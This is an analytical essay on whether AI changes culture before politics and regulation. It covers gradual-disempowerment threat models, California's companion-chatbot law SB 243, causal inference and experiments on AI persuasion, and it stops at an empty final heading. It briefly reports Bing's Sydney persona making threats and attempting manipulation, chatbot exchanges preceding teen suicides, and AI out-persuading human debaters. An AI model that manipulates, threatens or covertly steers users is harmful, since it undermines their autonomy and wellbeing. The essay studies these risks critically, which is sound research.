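# Causal pathways between culture, politics and regulation in AI governance

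## What culture, politics and regulation mean here, and how each can affect the others

AI governance is the use of laws, public bodies, company rules and social norms to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Writers disagree about what changes first. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that AI changes culture first and that politics, regulation and the economy follow, with humans losing influence at each step. Others think the sequence starts with competition between companies, rivalry between states, or institutions that were failing before AI arrived. The order matters because anyone who wants to keep humans in charge has to decide where to act first, and working on a late effect does little about its cause.

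A Californian law shows how hard it is to establish such an order even in a small case. On 13 October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, which covers companion chatbots, AI systems that talk with a user as a friend or partner would and sustain the relationship across conversations. Operators must remind minors that they are talking to a machine and keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and families can sue operators that break these rules. The law followed a public outcry. Two teenagers, Sewell Setzer III in Florida and Adam Raine in California, had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots, and both families went to court.

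The dates complicate the claim that the outcry caused the law. The technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) gave roughly that account, reporting that the bill met opposition at first and attracted much of its support after Raine's death. AGORA's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, dates the proposal to 30 January 2025. In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 8 April, the bill's author, Senator Steve Padilla, already gave Setzer's death as a reason to act. The Senate passed the bill by 28 votes to 5 on 3 June, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). Padilla did not write to every member of the legislature about Raine until August. His office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* reported final votes of 59 to 1 in the Assembly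 and 33 to 3 in the Senate.

The second wave of outrage came after the bill had already passed one house comfortably, and the Senate tally then moved by only a few votes. The outrage may not explain even that small shift, because the text had also changed, and a lighter bill can win votes without any outcry. The April version required third-party audits and steps against rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps users coming back. Neither requirement appears in the list of the bill's contents that Padilla's office gave at the signing.

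Other explanations fit the same events. Setzer's death may have moved the press and the senator separately, since a legislator can respond to a child's death without public pressure. The legislative campaign also produced some of the public attention, because Padilla and Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, held a press conference to call for the bill's passage. Industry influenced the outcome too. Child advocates preferred a different bill, AB 1064, which Newsom had not signed when CalMatters' *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids’ mental health* (2025) appeared. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that consumer advocates regard the law he did sign as friendly to industry. If public outcry alone had determined the result, the bill the advocates wanted would more likely have become law.

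### The terms

Culture means the beliefs, values, practices, art and media that people share and pass on. This broad definition comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which treats culture much as biologists treat species. Ideas and habits compete, and those that people readily copy persist. If teenagers learn from their friends to take their troubles to a chatbot, that habit is culture. A viral post that angers millions of people for a week becomes culture only if the anger leads to something people pass on, such as a rule among parents that no child talks to a chatbot alone. Polls measure opinion at one moment, so a jump in a single poll is weak evidence of cultural change.

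Politics is the contest over who holds public power and what they are under pressure to do. It includes Garcia's testimony, a governor's re-election campaign and a lobbyist's visit to a legislator. Regulation means binding public rules on how people build, sell or use AI, such as SB 243. An accord in which companies promise good behaviour, but which no court can enforce, is part of politics, and so is a company's own restraint. *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026) reports that Character.AI, the company whose chatbot Setzer used, stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18, but nothing in the decision itself prevents the company from reversing it. Binding rules can also be narrow. NPR found that Colorado's chatbot law exempts twelve categories of product, so counting statutes overstates how much regulation there is.

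Adoption is the extent to which people, firms and governments use AI and hand decisions to it. People can use AI without handing it decisions. For example, a cook who asks a chatbot for a recipe still decides what to eat. A firm that lets an AI system choose its suppliers has handed over a decision. In a 2025 survey that Tulfo and Liu cite, 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once, so use was widespread, though they may have handed few decisions to it. Here, the use itself counts as adoption, and the shared belief that such use is normal, or shameful, counts as culture. Culture also includes practices, but if every new use of AI counted as culture, the claim that AI changes culture first would be true by definition.

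Loss of human control means that humans as a whole can no longer steer the economy, the state and culture. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a small-scale example in which a corporate board changes direction against the advice of its AI systems and the share price plummets because the AI systems had the better strategy. The worry is that boards, ministries and voters will all find that overruling AI systems does them more harm than they can bear. A dictator who uses AI to rule everyone else is a different case, since some humans are then still steering.

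Gradual disempowerment leads to this state slowly, as AI replaces people in many small steps without a sudden takeover. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative form, in which people may live well while their share of influence shrinks, from an absolute form, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The likelihood of either form is an open question, and 80,000 Hours describes itself as very uncertain.

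### Three systems and what holds them in place

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument on three large systems: the economy, culture and states. They call a system aligned to the degree that it gives humans what they want. They think today's systems are fairly aligned in this sense, though not necessarily just. People maintain that alignment partly by explicit means, such as voting, striking, boycotting, choosing what to buy, criticising what they read and arguing over what schools should teach.

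The implicit means work without any such intention. A system that depends on human labour and thought cannot neglect human needs too much, because it would lose the people it depends on. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour has received around 60% for more than a century, so money keeps reaching people who spend it on things they want. States depend on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Harmful customs have also been limited, because a custom that ruined its community tended to disappear with it.

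Earlier technologies took over particular tasks and left people indispensable for the rest, but AI could in time replace human thought in nearly all of them. The implicit means would then disappear, and without them the explicit means would lose much of their force. A strike achieves little when machines can do the strikers' work, and a government that taxes AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who pay little tax. This can happen without anyone planning it, because firms and governments that insist on human judgement fall behind rivals that do not, and each step looks sensible to whoever takes it.

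Kulveit and colleagues support this argument with examples rather than measurements. They also presented it at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in a 2025 version whose title includes the label *Position*, meaning that the paper defends a view. The nearest thing to a test in the longer text is the rentier state, a country whose government lives on oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. Citizens of such countries engage less in politics, and rulers use the money to keep the loyalty of elites and the army. This evidence supports the claim about states more than the claim about culture. Culture is also hard to assess because, as Kulveit and colleagues concede in a footnote, it shapes the wants people would use to judge whether it serves them well.

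### Six influences

Each of the three systems can affect the other two, which makes six influences that Kulveit and colleagues discuss in an appendix.

Companies shape culture by advertising, funding the arts and owning media. Companies that have invested heavily in frontier AI already own most of the largest social media sites. Culture also affects the economy by shaping what people want to buy and where they are willing to work. If enough people come to see an industry as shameful, it may be unable to hire the talent it needs.

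Economic power influences the state through lobbying, donations and sometimes bribery. A Republican legislator in Colorado, for example, told NPR that a Google lobbyist had sought a sponsor for the state's chatbot bill. Politicians also look after the industries their voters depend on, even when nobody asks them to. Governments in turn affect economic power by deciding what counts as property, which contracts courts will enforce and whom to tax. SB 243, for instance, made certain chatbot failures a business cost by giving injured users grounds to sue.

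States influence culture when they write school curricula, fund the arts, create national holidays or forbid certain kinds of speech. Culture influences states through voters' values and, under less democratic governments, through popular pressure that can lead to reform or revolution. It also shapes politicians directly, because they grow up in the same culture as everyone else. For example, both parties' belief that children need special protection may explain a vote of 59 to 1 better than any news story does.

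Kulveit and colleagues call their list of six influences non-exhaustive and rank none of them first. In their summary, they illustrate the process with companies that use growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, but they do not claim that every such process starts with companies. Sahoo names culture as the entry point, a claim that their paper does not contain.

They also hold that these influences are "agnostic to human values", so a channel that usually helps keep a system aligned with those values can also push it away from them. For decades the tobacco industry used its money to sway governments and public attitudes. Cultural movements have supplied the justification for legal discrimination, and states have used their control of information to justify seizing property. Even a well-meant correction can backfire. If a state taxes AI profits and pays its citizens an income, it relieves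 their poverty but gains economic leverage over them and no longer needs their taxes. Evidence that culture moves politics would therefore not show whether it moves politics towards or away from human control.

The scheme is too coarse to show whether culture, politics or regulation changes first. "States" covers both politics and regulation, but the culture-first argument has to separate them because it claims that one changes before the other. Influence also runs both ways between every pair of systems, so each is both upstream and downstream of the others. Only evidence about particular changes can show which came first and whether the first caused the second.

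### Telling cause from correlation

Two events A and B are correlated when they occur together more often than they would by chance, that is, when p(A and B) > p(A) × p(B). The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that such a correlation has one of three explanations: A causes B, B causes A, or some earlier event C, called a common cause, causes both. If A is a public outcry and B is a law, the second explanation is reverse causation, as when hearings on a bill generate the news stories that upset the public.

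The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through Reichenbach's example of a touring theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady each fall ill on 17% of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9% of nights (0.17 × 0.17), but both are ill on 7.3%. They eat at the same restaurants, where the food is bad on one night in ten, and neither infects the other. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill on nights with bad food and a 10% chance on other nights. Both fall ill on 64% of the bad-food nights (0.8 × 0.8), so their illnesses are uncorrelated within that group. Reichenbach says that the common cause "screens off" one effect from the other. Philosophers dispute whether his principle holds everywhere, especially in quantum physics, but it works well enough as a guide to what to check before calling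 a correlation a cause.

Advances in AI capability can be a common cause of changes in culture, politics and regulation. Once chatbots could hold a convincing conversation, some users grew attached to them and some came to harm. Newspapers reported this, companies saw a market to win and then defend, and legislators began drafting bills. Opinion, business and law could all change within a couple of years even if none of them influenced the others. Tulfo and Liu report 464 bills on chatbot safeguards and AI in health care since 2025, from 49 states and the District of Columbia. A common cause would explain why so many states with such different politics acted at almost the same time. Tulfo and Liu say that lawsuits over children's deaths helped to spur the bills, which is compatible with this explanation because the lawsuits also depended on the technology. Several causes can also influence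 a single decision to sign a law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's latest companion law in October 2026, she was fighting for re-election amid growing warnings about the speed of AI development, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).

Comparing places with the same technology partly controls for this common cause. Much the same chatbots are on sale across the United States, yet twelve states had passed companion laws by September 2026 and the others had not, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Capability alone cannot explain that difference, so local opinion, party control or lobbying must account for it. Over longer periods the causes are harder to separate, because capability itself depends on investment, public enthusiasm and what the law permits.

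The order of events is mainly useful for ruling out causes. The outcry of August 2025 cannot have caused a bill that Padilla had introduced in January. But an earlier event does not necessarily cause a later one, since a third factor may cause both. A barometer falls before a storm, for example, because a drop in air pressure causes both. Researchers often try to avoid reverse causation by comparing last year's value of a supposed cause with this year's outcome. *Lagged Explanatory Variables and the Estimation of Causal Effect* (Bellemare, Masaki and Pepinsky, 2017) shows that they must then assume that no hidden factor carries over from one year to the next, which they cannot test. In a comparison of public opinion in 2025 with AI laws in 2026, AI capability is such a factor.

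A stronger method compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, sets out the usual notation. Each person or place has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the supposed cause and Y(0) without it, and the effect is the difference between them. For California, Y(1) is what the legislature did after the outcry and Y(0) is what it would have done without one, which nobody can observe. A randomised experiment addresses this problem by comparing groups. The researcher assigns the treatment at random, with known probabilities, so that in a large sample the groups otherwise differ only by chance. Researchers can randomise which individuals discuss a political issue with a chatbot, for example, but they cannot randomise which states have a public outcry.

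Sometimes people are assigned to groups almost as they would be in an experiment, without researchers arranging it. After a redrawing of districts, state senators in Texas, Arkansas and Illinois received two-year or four-year terms by lottery (in Texas they drew slips of paper from a bowl), and Titiunik compared how the two groups behaved in office. Copenhagen used no lottery in 1996 when it gave four of its fifteen districts their own local administration. Lassen later compared turnout in a referendum on whether to extend the scheme. Officials had picked the four districts as representative of the city, so the comparison depends on how well they chose. Many researchers call both cases natural experiments. Titiunik would reserve the term for studies in which an outside factor assigns the treatment and nobody knows the exact probabilities, and she warns against treating these studies as nearly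 randomised. They do have a clear before and after, and an outside factor explains who was exposed.

None of these methods settles a single case. When both actors are ill, the chance that the food was bad is about 88%, so on roughly one such night in eight there is another explanation. For SB 243, the useful evidence is the kind historians use: drafts, letters, votes and records of who met whom. To learn whether outcries cause AI laws in general, a researcher would want to compare states that had an outcry with states that did not, where the difference arose for reasons unrelated to their politics. Where a victim lived comes close to providing such a difference, but the press covered Setzer's story nationwide, and Florida, his home state, is not among the twelve on Tobey and colleagues' list.

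## The argument that culture comes first

The most explicit version of the culture-first argument fills one paragraph of *Memetic Capture*, which Sahoo wrote for a workshop at the 2026 ICML conference. He starts from the idea that people form their values through culture and then use those values to govern the economy and the state. If culture goes wrong, he reasons, whatever people govern by it goes wrong too. As a numbered argument it runs like this:

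1. AI changes culture, so that culture serves people less well.
2. The changed culture changes politics.
3. The changed politics changes economic regulation.
4. The changed regulation speeds up AI adoption.
5. Wider adoption changes culture further, and the sequence repeats.

He concludes that culture is "the entry point of the disempowerment spiral".

Companion chatbots illustrate how this might happen. Suppose millions of people get used to confiding in a chatbot and come to see it as an ordinary kind of friend. A candidate who wants to restrict companion chatbots then loses votes, the legislature lets the restrictions lapse, companies sell the chatbots to more people, and the next generation finds them even more ordinary.

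The example works only because its culture becomes more welcoming to AI. At each step Sahoo uses the word "misaligned", meaning that a system fails to give people what they want, but misaligned regulation can be strict. A frightened public might demand a ban on AI tutors that would have helped most pupils. The ban would serve people badly, but it would slow adoption. The fourth premise therefore depends on the extra assumption that AI makes culture more welcoming to AI, which Sahoo does not argue for when he sets out the chain.

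The paper is best treated as a proposal. Sahoo is its only author, and workshop reviewers usually ask for less than main-conference reviewers do. His affiliation still reads "City, Country", the template's placeholder. More importantly, he reports no data of his own. Most of the paper describes a scheme for governing AI's effects on culture, and only one sentence covers the causal chain. A formal result in the appendix states that, under this scheme, cultural damage could not spread to politics unnoticed for long, but that result assumes the chain exists. The argument may still be right, but the evidence for it has to come from other people's work.

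### Memetic capture and its three mechanisms

The paper's title comes from "meme", a word for an idea or habit that spreads as people copy it. Sahoo's definition of memetic capture requires three things. AI agents gradually displace people in making, selecting, passing on and disputing culture. Culture then mostly stops serving human flourishing or responding to what people want. Finally, people can no longer recognise that the displacement has happened. A country where AI wrote every song would not count as captured if listeners liked the songs and could still get different ones by asking.

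Sahoo describes three ways the displacement could occur. One is displacement in production, in which AI makes the stories, pictures and music that people used to make. A café that once paid for recorded songs can generate a soundtrack to suit its customers at almost no cost, and musicians lose income and listeners. Making better work may not protect them, because a 2024 study by Porter and Machery, which Sahoo cites, found that readers could not tell AI poems from human ones and rated the AI poems more favourably.

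Displacement in selection concerns who decides what other people get to see. Booksellers, radio producers and teachers used to make most of these choices, and recommendation software now makes many of them. Sahoo gives the example of Indigenous languages and oral traditions, which AI systems trained mostly on English-language, Western material represent poorly. As more culture passes through such systems, those traditions become harder to find and harder to make a living from, although nobody decided to exclude them. Kulveit and colleagues draw a different lesson from Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures remain marginal within modern states even though digital tools have helped many of their artists produce and share more work than before. A culture can flourish and still lack influence, so counting songs or books would not reveal the loss.

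Displacement in participation, which Sahoo considers the most profound of the three, is a change in whom people talk to as they work out what they believe. A teenager who doubts her parents' religion might once have argued about it with a cousin. If she argues with a chatbot instead, the cousin never hears her doubts or has to answer them. Sahoo thinks conversations like the one with the cousin keep culture tied to human experience, and he worries that the tie breaks when one participant is a machine.

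He also gives a small real example, Microsoft's Bing Chat. In February 2023 users found that long conversations with it could bring out a persona called Sydney, with declarations of love, threats and attempts at manipulation. Transcripts spread through newspapers and social media, and then into the text companies used to train later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting produce similar behaviour in an unrelated model, Llama 3.1 405B.

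Sahoo calls Sydney an example of memetic capture on a micro scale, but the case does not fit his definition. People noticed Sydney within days, journalists wrote about it, and companies now usually adjust their products to stop the pattern from appearing. People also did much of the spreading. Sydney does show, more modestly, that a pattern of machine behaviour can pass from one generation of models to the next through the public.

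### Ideas that no longer need living hosts

Kulveit and colleagues use an evolutionary argument to explain why a culture that AI helps to make could turn out worse for people. Some ideas, such as recipes and methods of settling disputes, help the people who hold them, while others spread at their expense. Both kinds have needed living people to remember and repeat them. Ruinous ideas tended to decline along with their communities, which limited how harmful a lasting idea could be, though Kulveit and colleagues grant that this protection was far from perfect. If AI systems can store, vary and pass on ideas, the spread of an idea will also depend on how easily machines can understand and transmit it, and the limit will weaken.

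Jan Kulveit, the paper's first author, illustrates the limit in a later essay, *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa, had a vision and prophesied that the dead would return with finer herds and expel the British if her people first killed their cattle and got rid of their grain. A cattle disease was spreading at the time, which made the prophecy easier to believe. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, some 40,000 people starved within about a year, and survivors had to ask the colonisers for help. Kulveit argues that nobody holds the belief today because it destroyed the community that held it.

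He then borrows an idea from epidemiology. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly spreads badly, so the viruses that last tend to be less deadly. This limit disappears if a virus lives mainly in one species and only occasionally infects another, because deaths in the second species hardly affect its spread. Harm to people would likewise hardly affect the spread of ideas that circulate mainly among AI systems. A harmless early example is a recipe that human cooks would not have settled on, because they have to eat the results. In May 2024 Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, drawing on an eleven-year-old joke from the web forum Reddit. A journalist tried the recipe and wrote about it, and AI systems were soon citing her article in support of adding an eighth of a cup of glue.

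The essay also gives the direction missing from Sahoo's chain. Kulveit expects people to develop a culture that explains why handing the future to AI is right, and he thinks the most likely harmful ideas are those that persuade people to spend their resources on spreading them. Voting would not protect people in that case, and he writes that if the Xhosa had voted, they would have chosen to kill the cattle.

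Readers of *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* objected to its central argument. The Xhosa did not die out and now number more than nine million, so the belief must have ended mostly because survivors gave it up after it failed. This is a different safeguard from the death of the host, and AI carriers would not remove it as long as people could see the harm and change their minds. One commenter noted that this kind of learning works well when a small group suffers visibly and early, but badly when a belief spreads everywhere at once or does its damage late. Another pointed out that Chinese immortality elixirs poisoned people for centuries, so the old limit on harmful beliefs was already weak wherever harm came slowly.

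Others questioned the comparison with a virus. They argued that when an idea no longer depends on human survival, selection stops favouring ideas that keep people alive but doesn't start favouring ideas that harm them. Most of the world's ideas have never depended on the Xhosa, for example, and world culture has not evolved to destroy them. Social media already spreads ideas largely regardless of whether they are good for the people who believe them, and one commenter thought its effects were probably bad but not existential. He put the chance of an existential version of the problem with AI at perhaps 10%, provided that people have trustworthy AI advisers. Another reader thought that people who kept their wealth could keep machine culture out of their lives. Kulveit answered that culture helps set people's goals, so wealth does not make them immune.

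AI systems also still run on hardware that people build, power and repair. For now, an idea that ruined its human believers on a large scale would ruin its machine carriers too. The host-survival limit would disappear only late, once AI could keep itself going. The evolutionary argument therefore supports a claim about how bad things could eventually get, but gives little evidence about which system changes first. Things other than AI can also weaken the limit. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Kulveit and colleagues discuss, argues that weaker selection for customs that promote welfare could cause catastrophic harm through what he calls cultural drift.

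### What the social media precedent supports

Sahoo cites social media as evidence that the process has already begun. He writes that recommendation algorithms have radicalised political discourse, shifted election results and eroded trust in institutions, all within a decade of deployment. If that is correct, the first two premises have a precedent. But his three claims about the algorithms are causal, so the works he cites would have to show that the algorithms caused these changes.

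The only work Sahoo cites in the main text is Gillespie's 2014 book chapter *The Relevance of Algorithms*, which examined how search engines, feeds and lists of trending topics determine what counts as relevant. Gillespie called the chapter a "conceptual map" and listed six ways such algorithms matter politically, including what an index leaves out and how users change their habits to suit the software. Such a map shows researchers where to look for effects but doesn't estimate how many votes a feed moved. Gillespie also warned against putting "the technology in the explanatory driver's seat", as Sahoo's summary does, and asked scholars to study the human and institutional choices behind the software.

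In an appendix, Sahoo also cites *The Marketplace of Attention*, a 2014 book by the communication scholar James Webster. The book is an awkward choice to support a claim about radicalisation. Webster told the American Press Institute that closed camps of loyal users are "very very hard to find", and that people who visit an extreme right-wing site are also likely to visit mainstream ones. He rejected the idea that unseen recommenders control what people think, because that would require people to spend their whole lives inside one platform. According to the Social Science Research Council's description of the book, he argues that fragmented audiences do not signal polarisation.

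Webster does support a weaker claim. Social scientists usually assume that people bring fixed preferences to the media, but he told his interviewer that the media system "almost certainly" also gives people preferences they would not otherwise have. This fits a general form of the first premise, but it does not establish that the new preferences are worse for people or that they change elections.

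The dates are a further problem, because two works published in 2014 could not have measured how feeds affected politics in the second half of that decade. These citations do not show that social media had the effects Sahoo describes, though it may have had all of them. He also treats recommendation algorithms in two ways that are in tension. Early in the paper he places them among the older technologies that shaped human participation in culture without replacing it, but later he uses them as a clear example of displacement.

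### Four meanings of "entry point"

Sahoo's conclusion would be unclear even if every premise were true, because "entry point" has several possible meanings. It could mean the route an influence actually takes, another route open to it, the best place to intervene, or the factor that accounts for most of the effect.

| Meaning | What it says about culture | Premises it depends on | What else must be true |
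|---|---|---|---|
| First in time | Culture changes before politics, regulation and the economy | 1 and 2 | No earlier change in one of the others produced the cultural change |
| Largest cause | Without the cultural change, most of the loss of human control would not happen | 1 to 4, all with strong effects | Rival causes, such as competition between firms, contribute less |
| Least defended | Culture has weaker safeguards than the economy or the state | 1 | Someone has compared the safeguards |
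| Best place to intervene | Effort spent on protecting culture prevents more loss of control than the same effort elsewhere | 2 to 4 | Someone can protect culture without creating a worse problem |

Sahoo argues most fully that culture is the least defended system, because the people who suffer a loss of culture do not notice it. The host-survival argument is also relevant to this claim, since it describes the removal of a safeguard. Neither argument shows that culture changes first or that cultural change does most of the damage. Sahoo has not been consistent about the largest cause. A few months earlier, in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), he named short-sighted policy the "primary mechanism" of gradual disempowerment.

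Even if culture were the largest cause, the best place to intervene could be elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that protects people from harmful AI culture becomes the judge of acceptable expression, and so gains power over the citizens who are supposed to hold it to account. Sahoo's own remedy acts mainly through regulation and adoption rather than culture. He wants companies to obtain permission before they release any new class of AI product with cultural effects, and citizens' assemblies to write binding standards for such products. He wants these laws in place early because he thinks that once AI has changed what people want, they may no longer ask for protection.

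### Whether adoption comes first

If the argument means that culture changes first in time, it has a problem, because all three kinds of displacement presuppose adoption. An AI system that nobody uses cannot write anyone's songs, choose anyone's news or become anyone's confidant. The first and fifth premises are therefore the same claim, that adopted AI changes culture, and the causal chain becomes a loop in which adoption affects culture, culture affects politics, politics affects regulation and regulation affects adoption. No step in a loop comes first, so something outside it has to start it, and a company's decision to release a product is an obvious candidate. Films and novels about AI can change attitudes before anyone has used it, but in that case people, rather than AI, are changing culture.

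The best reply is that trying AI differs from depending on it. Some people will try a new chatbot out of curiosity or loneliness whatever their neighbours think. Kulveit and colleagues observe that few people get limitless affection and patience from others, and that AI can readily supply both. Early use of this kind requires no new law and no change in shared values. But before a school lets a chatbot counsel its pupils or a court lets one draft its judgments, enough people must find the arrangement acceptable, and early use may be what leads them to accept it. On this account, adoption comes in two stages with a cultural change between them, so culture is the first of the three large systems to shift, even though some use of AI precedes that shift.

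This reply preserves much of the argument, but it abandons the simple claim that culture comes first and depends on the assumption that institutions wait for public acceptance before they hand over decisions. Many institutions do not have to wait. For example, a manufacturer can let an AI system choose its suppliers without its customers knowing, which changes the economy but not the culture. To defend the revised claim, Sahoo would need cases in which shared attitudes changed before firms and ministries did, and he gives none.

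### Whether the loop amplifies a change

The word "spiral" implies that a change does not fade as it travels around the loop. The five premises do not establish this, because a change can fade even if every link in the loop is real. Whether it fades depends on the loop gain, which is the product of the strengths of all the links. A strength of 0.5 means that a change of 1 in the cause produces a change of 0.5 in the effect.

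Nobody has measured these strengths for AI, so the numbers here are invented. Let culture stand for how willing people are to leave things to AI, politics for the pressure to loosen rules, and regulation for how loose the rules are. Suppose that culture moves politics with a strength of 0.5, politics moves regulation with 0.4, regulation moves adoption with 0.3, and adoption moves culture with 0.5. A shift of 1 in culture then moves politics by 0.5, regulation by 0.2 and adoption by 0.06, and it comes back to culture as an extra 0.03. The next trip round adds 0.0009. If g is the gain, the total is

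1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 / (1 − g),

as long as g lies between −1 and 1. With a gain of 0.03 the shift ends at about 1.03. All five premises are true in this example, and no spiral follows.

| Case | Culture to politics | Politics to regulation | Regulation to adoption | Adoption to culture | Gain | A shift of 1 ends at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
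| Every link doubled | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.92 |
| Gain of one | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.00 | No limit |
| One link negative | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.03 | 0.97 |
| Doubled, one link negative | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −1.0 | −0.48 | 0.68 |

The gain does not depend on the choice of units. Counting hours of use instead of users would make the number for one link larger and the number for the next proportionally smaller, so their product would stay the same.

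Doubling the strength of every link still leaves the gain below one. To reach one, all four links would have to be about 2.4 times their starting strength. If only the link from adoption to culture grew, it would have to rise from 0.5 to nearly 17. In general, the four strengths have to multiply to one, so a cultural change would have to pass through elections, legislatures and markets and return at full strength. This is a demanding condition because a longer chain gives the change more places to weaken, and voters also care about prices, legislators also listen to lobbyists, and buyers also consider what a product can do.

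A shorter loop, in which culture raises AI adoption directly rather than through law, may therefore matter more. Kulveit and colleagues describe network effects of this kind: once much of culture runs through AI, people who avoid AI find it harder to take part. If the link from culture to adoption had a strength of 0.6, the short loop alone would have a gain of 0.30. Both loops together would have a gain of 0.33 and turn a shift of 1 into about 1.49. Almost all of the amplification would bypass politics and regulation, so someone could believe that AI and culture reinforce each other but reject Sahoo's chain as the main route.

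The danger could still be large if the gain is low. At the starting values, if new AI products push culture by 1 every year and the shifts last, culture moves by about 10.3 in ten years. Almost all of this comes directly from the products, and the loop adds only 3%. The strengths could also grow, so a loop that fades today might amplify changes later. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence over each system as it stops depending on them, which would leave fewer people able to interrupt a change as it passes around the loop. In practice, growth would eventually slow because AI use cannot spread beyond the whole population, so a gain above one leads to loss of human control only if people can no longer steer by the time growth slows.

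If one link in the loop is negative, the loop counteracts the original shift. After the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, more use of companion chatbots seems to have made some parents and legislators warier of them, which would make the link from adoption to culture negative. Wariness then leads to tighter rules, which reduce use and undo part of the shift. If the reaction is larger than the shift that caused it, the loop overshoots. With a gain of −1.2, a shift of 1 towards AI produces a reaction of 1.2 against it, then a swing of 1.44 back, and the swings keep growing. A second negative link would make the gain positive again. For example, if use made the public warier, but companies responded by lobbying so hard that the rules became looser, adoption could keep rising while the public liked AI less and less.

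## Whether AI systems change beliefs and values

The culture-first argument begins with the premise that AI changes culture. Experiments can test part of this premise directly, because researchers can randomly assign people to argue with a chatbot, write with one or scroll through an algorithmic feed. Most of these experiments measure opinions, often within minutes, which is not enough to show that culture has changed. A man whom a chatbot persuades to support higher fuel taxes might return to his old view within months, or keep the new one without influencing anyone around him or changing his mind about anything else. An effect counts as cultural here if it lasts, spreads to people who never used the AI, and changes values as well as opinions on single issues.

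### Conversations that aim to persuade

In the largest of these experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, instructed each model to argue for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after. After about nine minutes of conversation, participants agreed with the position by an average of 9.4 points more than people who had no persuasive conversation. Models were more persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence than when instructed to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

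*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including ordinary survey workers, professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The AI systems and the humans all argued by text about the same ten British policy proposals, with people who did not know whether their partner was human. Relative to a chat about a neutral topic, the AI systems moved agreement by about 13 points, the debaters by 8.3, the canvassers by 6.9 and the survey workers by 4.7.

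The AI systems seem to have won by writing much more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI systems write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

Most of the effect wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues went back to 2,782 of their participants after five to ten months and found that the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. They preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up, so it deserves somewhat less weight.

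Still, the fading appears to slow down. If people lost 60% of the effect every month, only about 1% would remain after five months, but the follow-up found about 15%. This comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments used different models and issues. The remaining effect of one 14-minute conversation is small, at two points, but some people talk to a companion chatbot every day, and it is not known whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

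Conversations with AI models change opinions about candidates less than opinions about policies. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments around elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to the summary in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of that increase remained after a month. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs produced shifts of at least 10 points.

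Voters had presumably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump. If settled opinions are harder to change, values should be harder still, so large effects on unfamiliar policies would be a poor guide to how AI affects values. However, even 2 or 3 points is a large effect for an election campaign, since Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point.

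All of these conversations took place under favourable conditions. The researchers paid people to take part, and in the election experiments participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Outside a survey, most people would not spend fifteen minutes debating housing policy with a chatbot. Some people are also harder to persuade than the average results suggest. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a smaller experiment with 336 participants, people with moderate views seemed more open to persuasion, while people with extreme views sometimes held firmly to their position when the chatbot disagreed.

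People can change their attitudes without changing their behaviour, so Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also gave participants a £1 bonus and asked how much of it they would donate to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and talking to a canvasser by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered a new bonus and could detect neither effect.

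### Persuasion and accuracy

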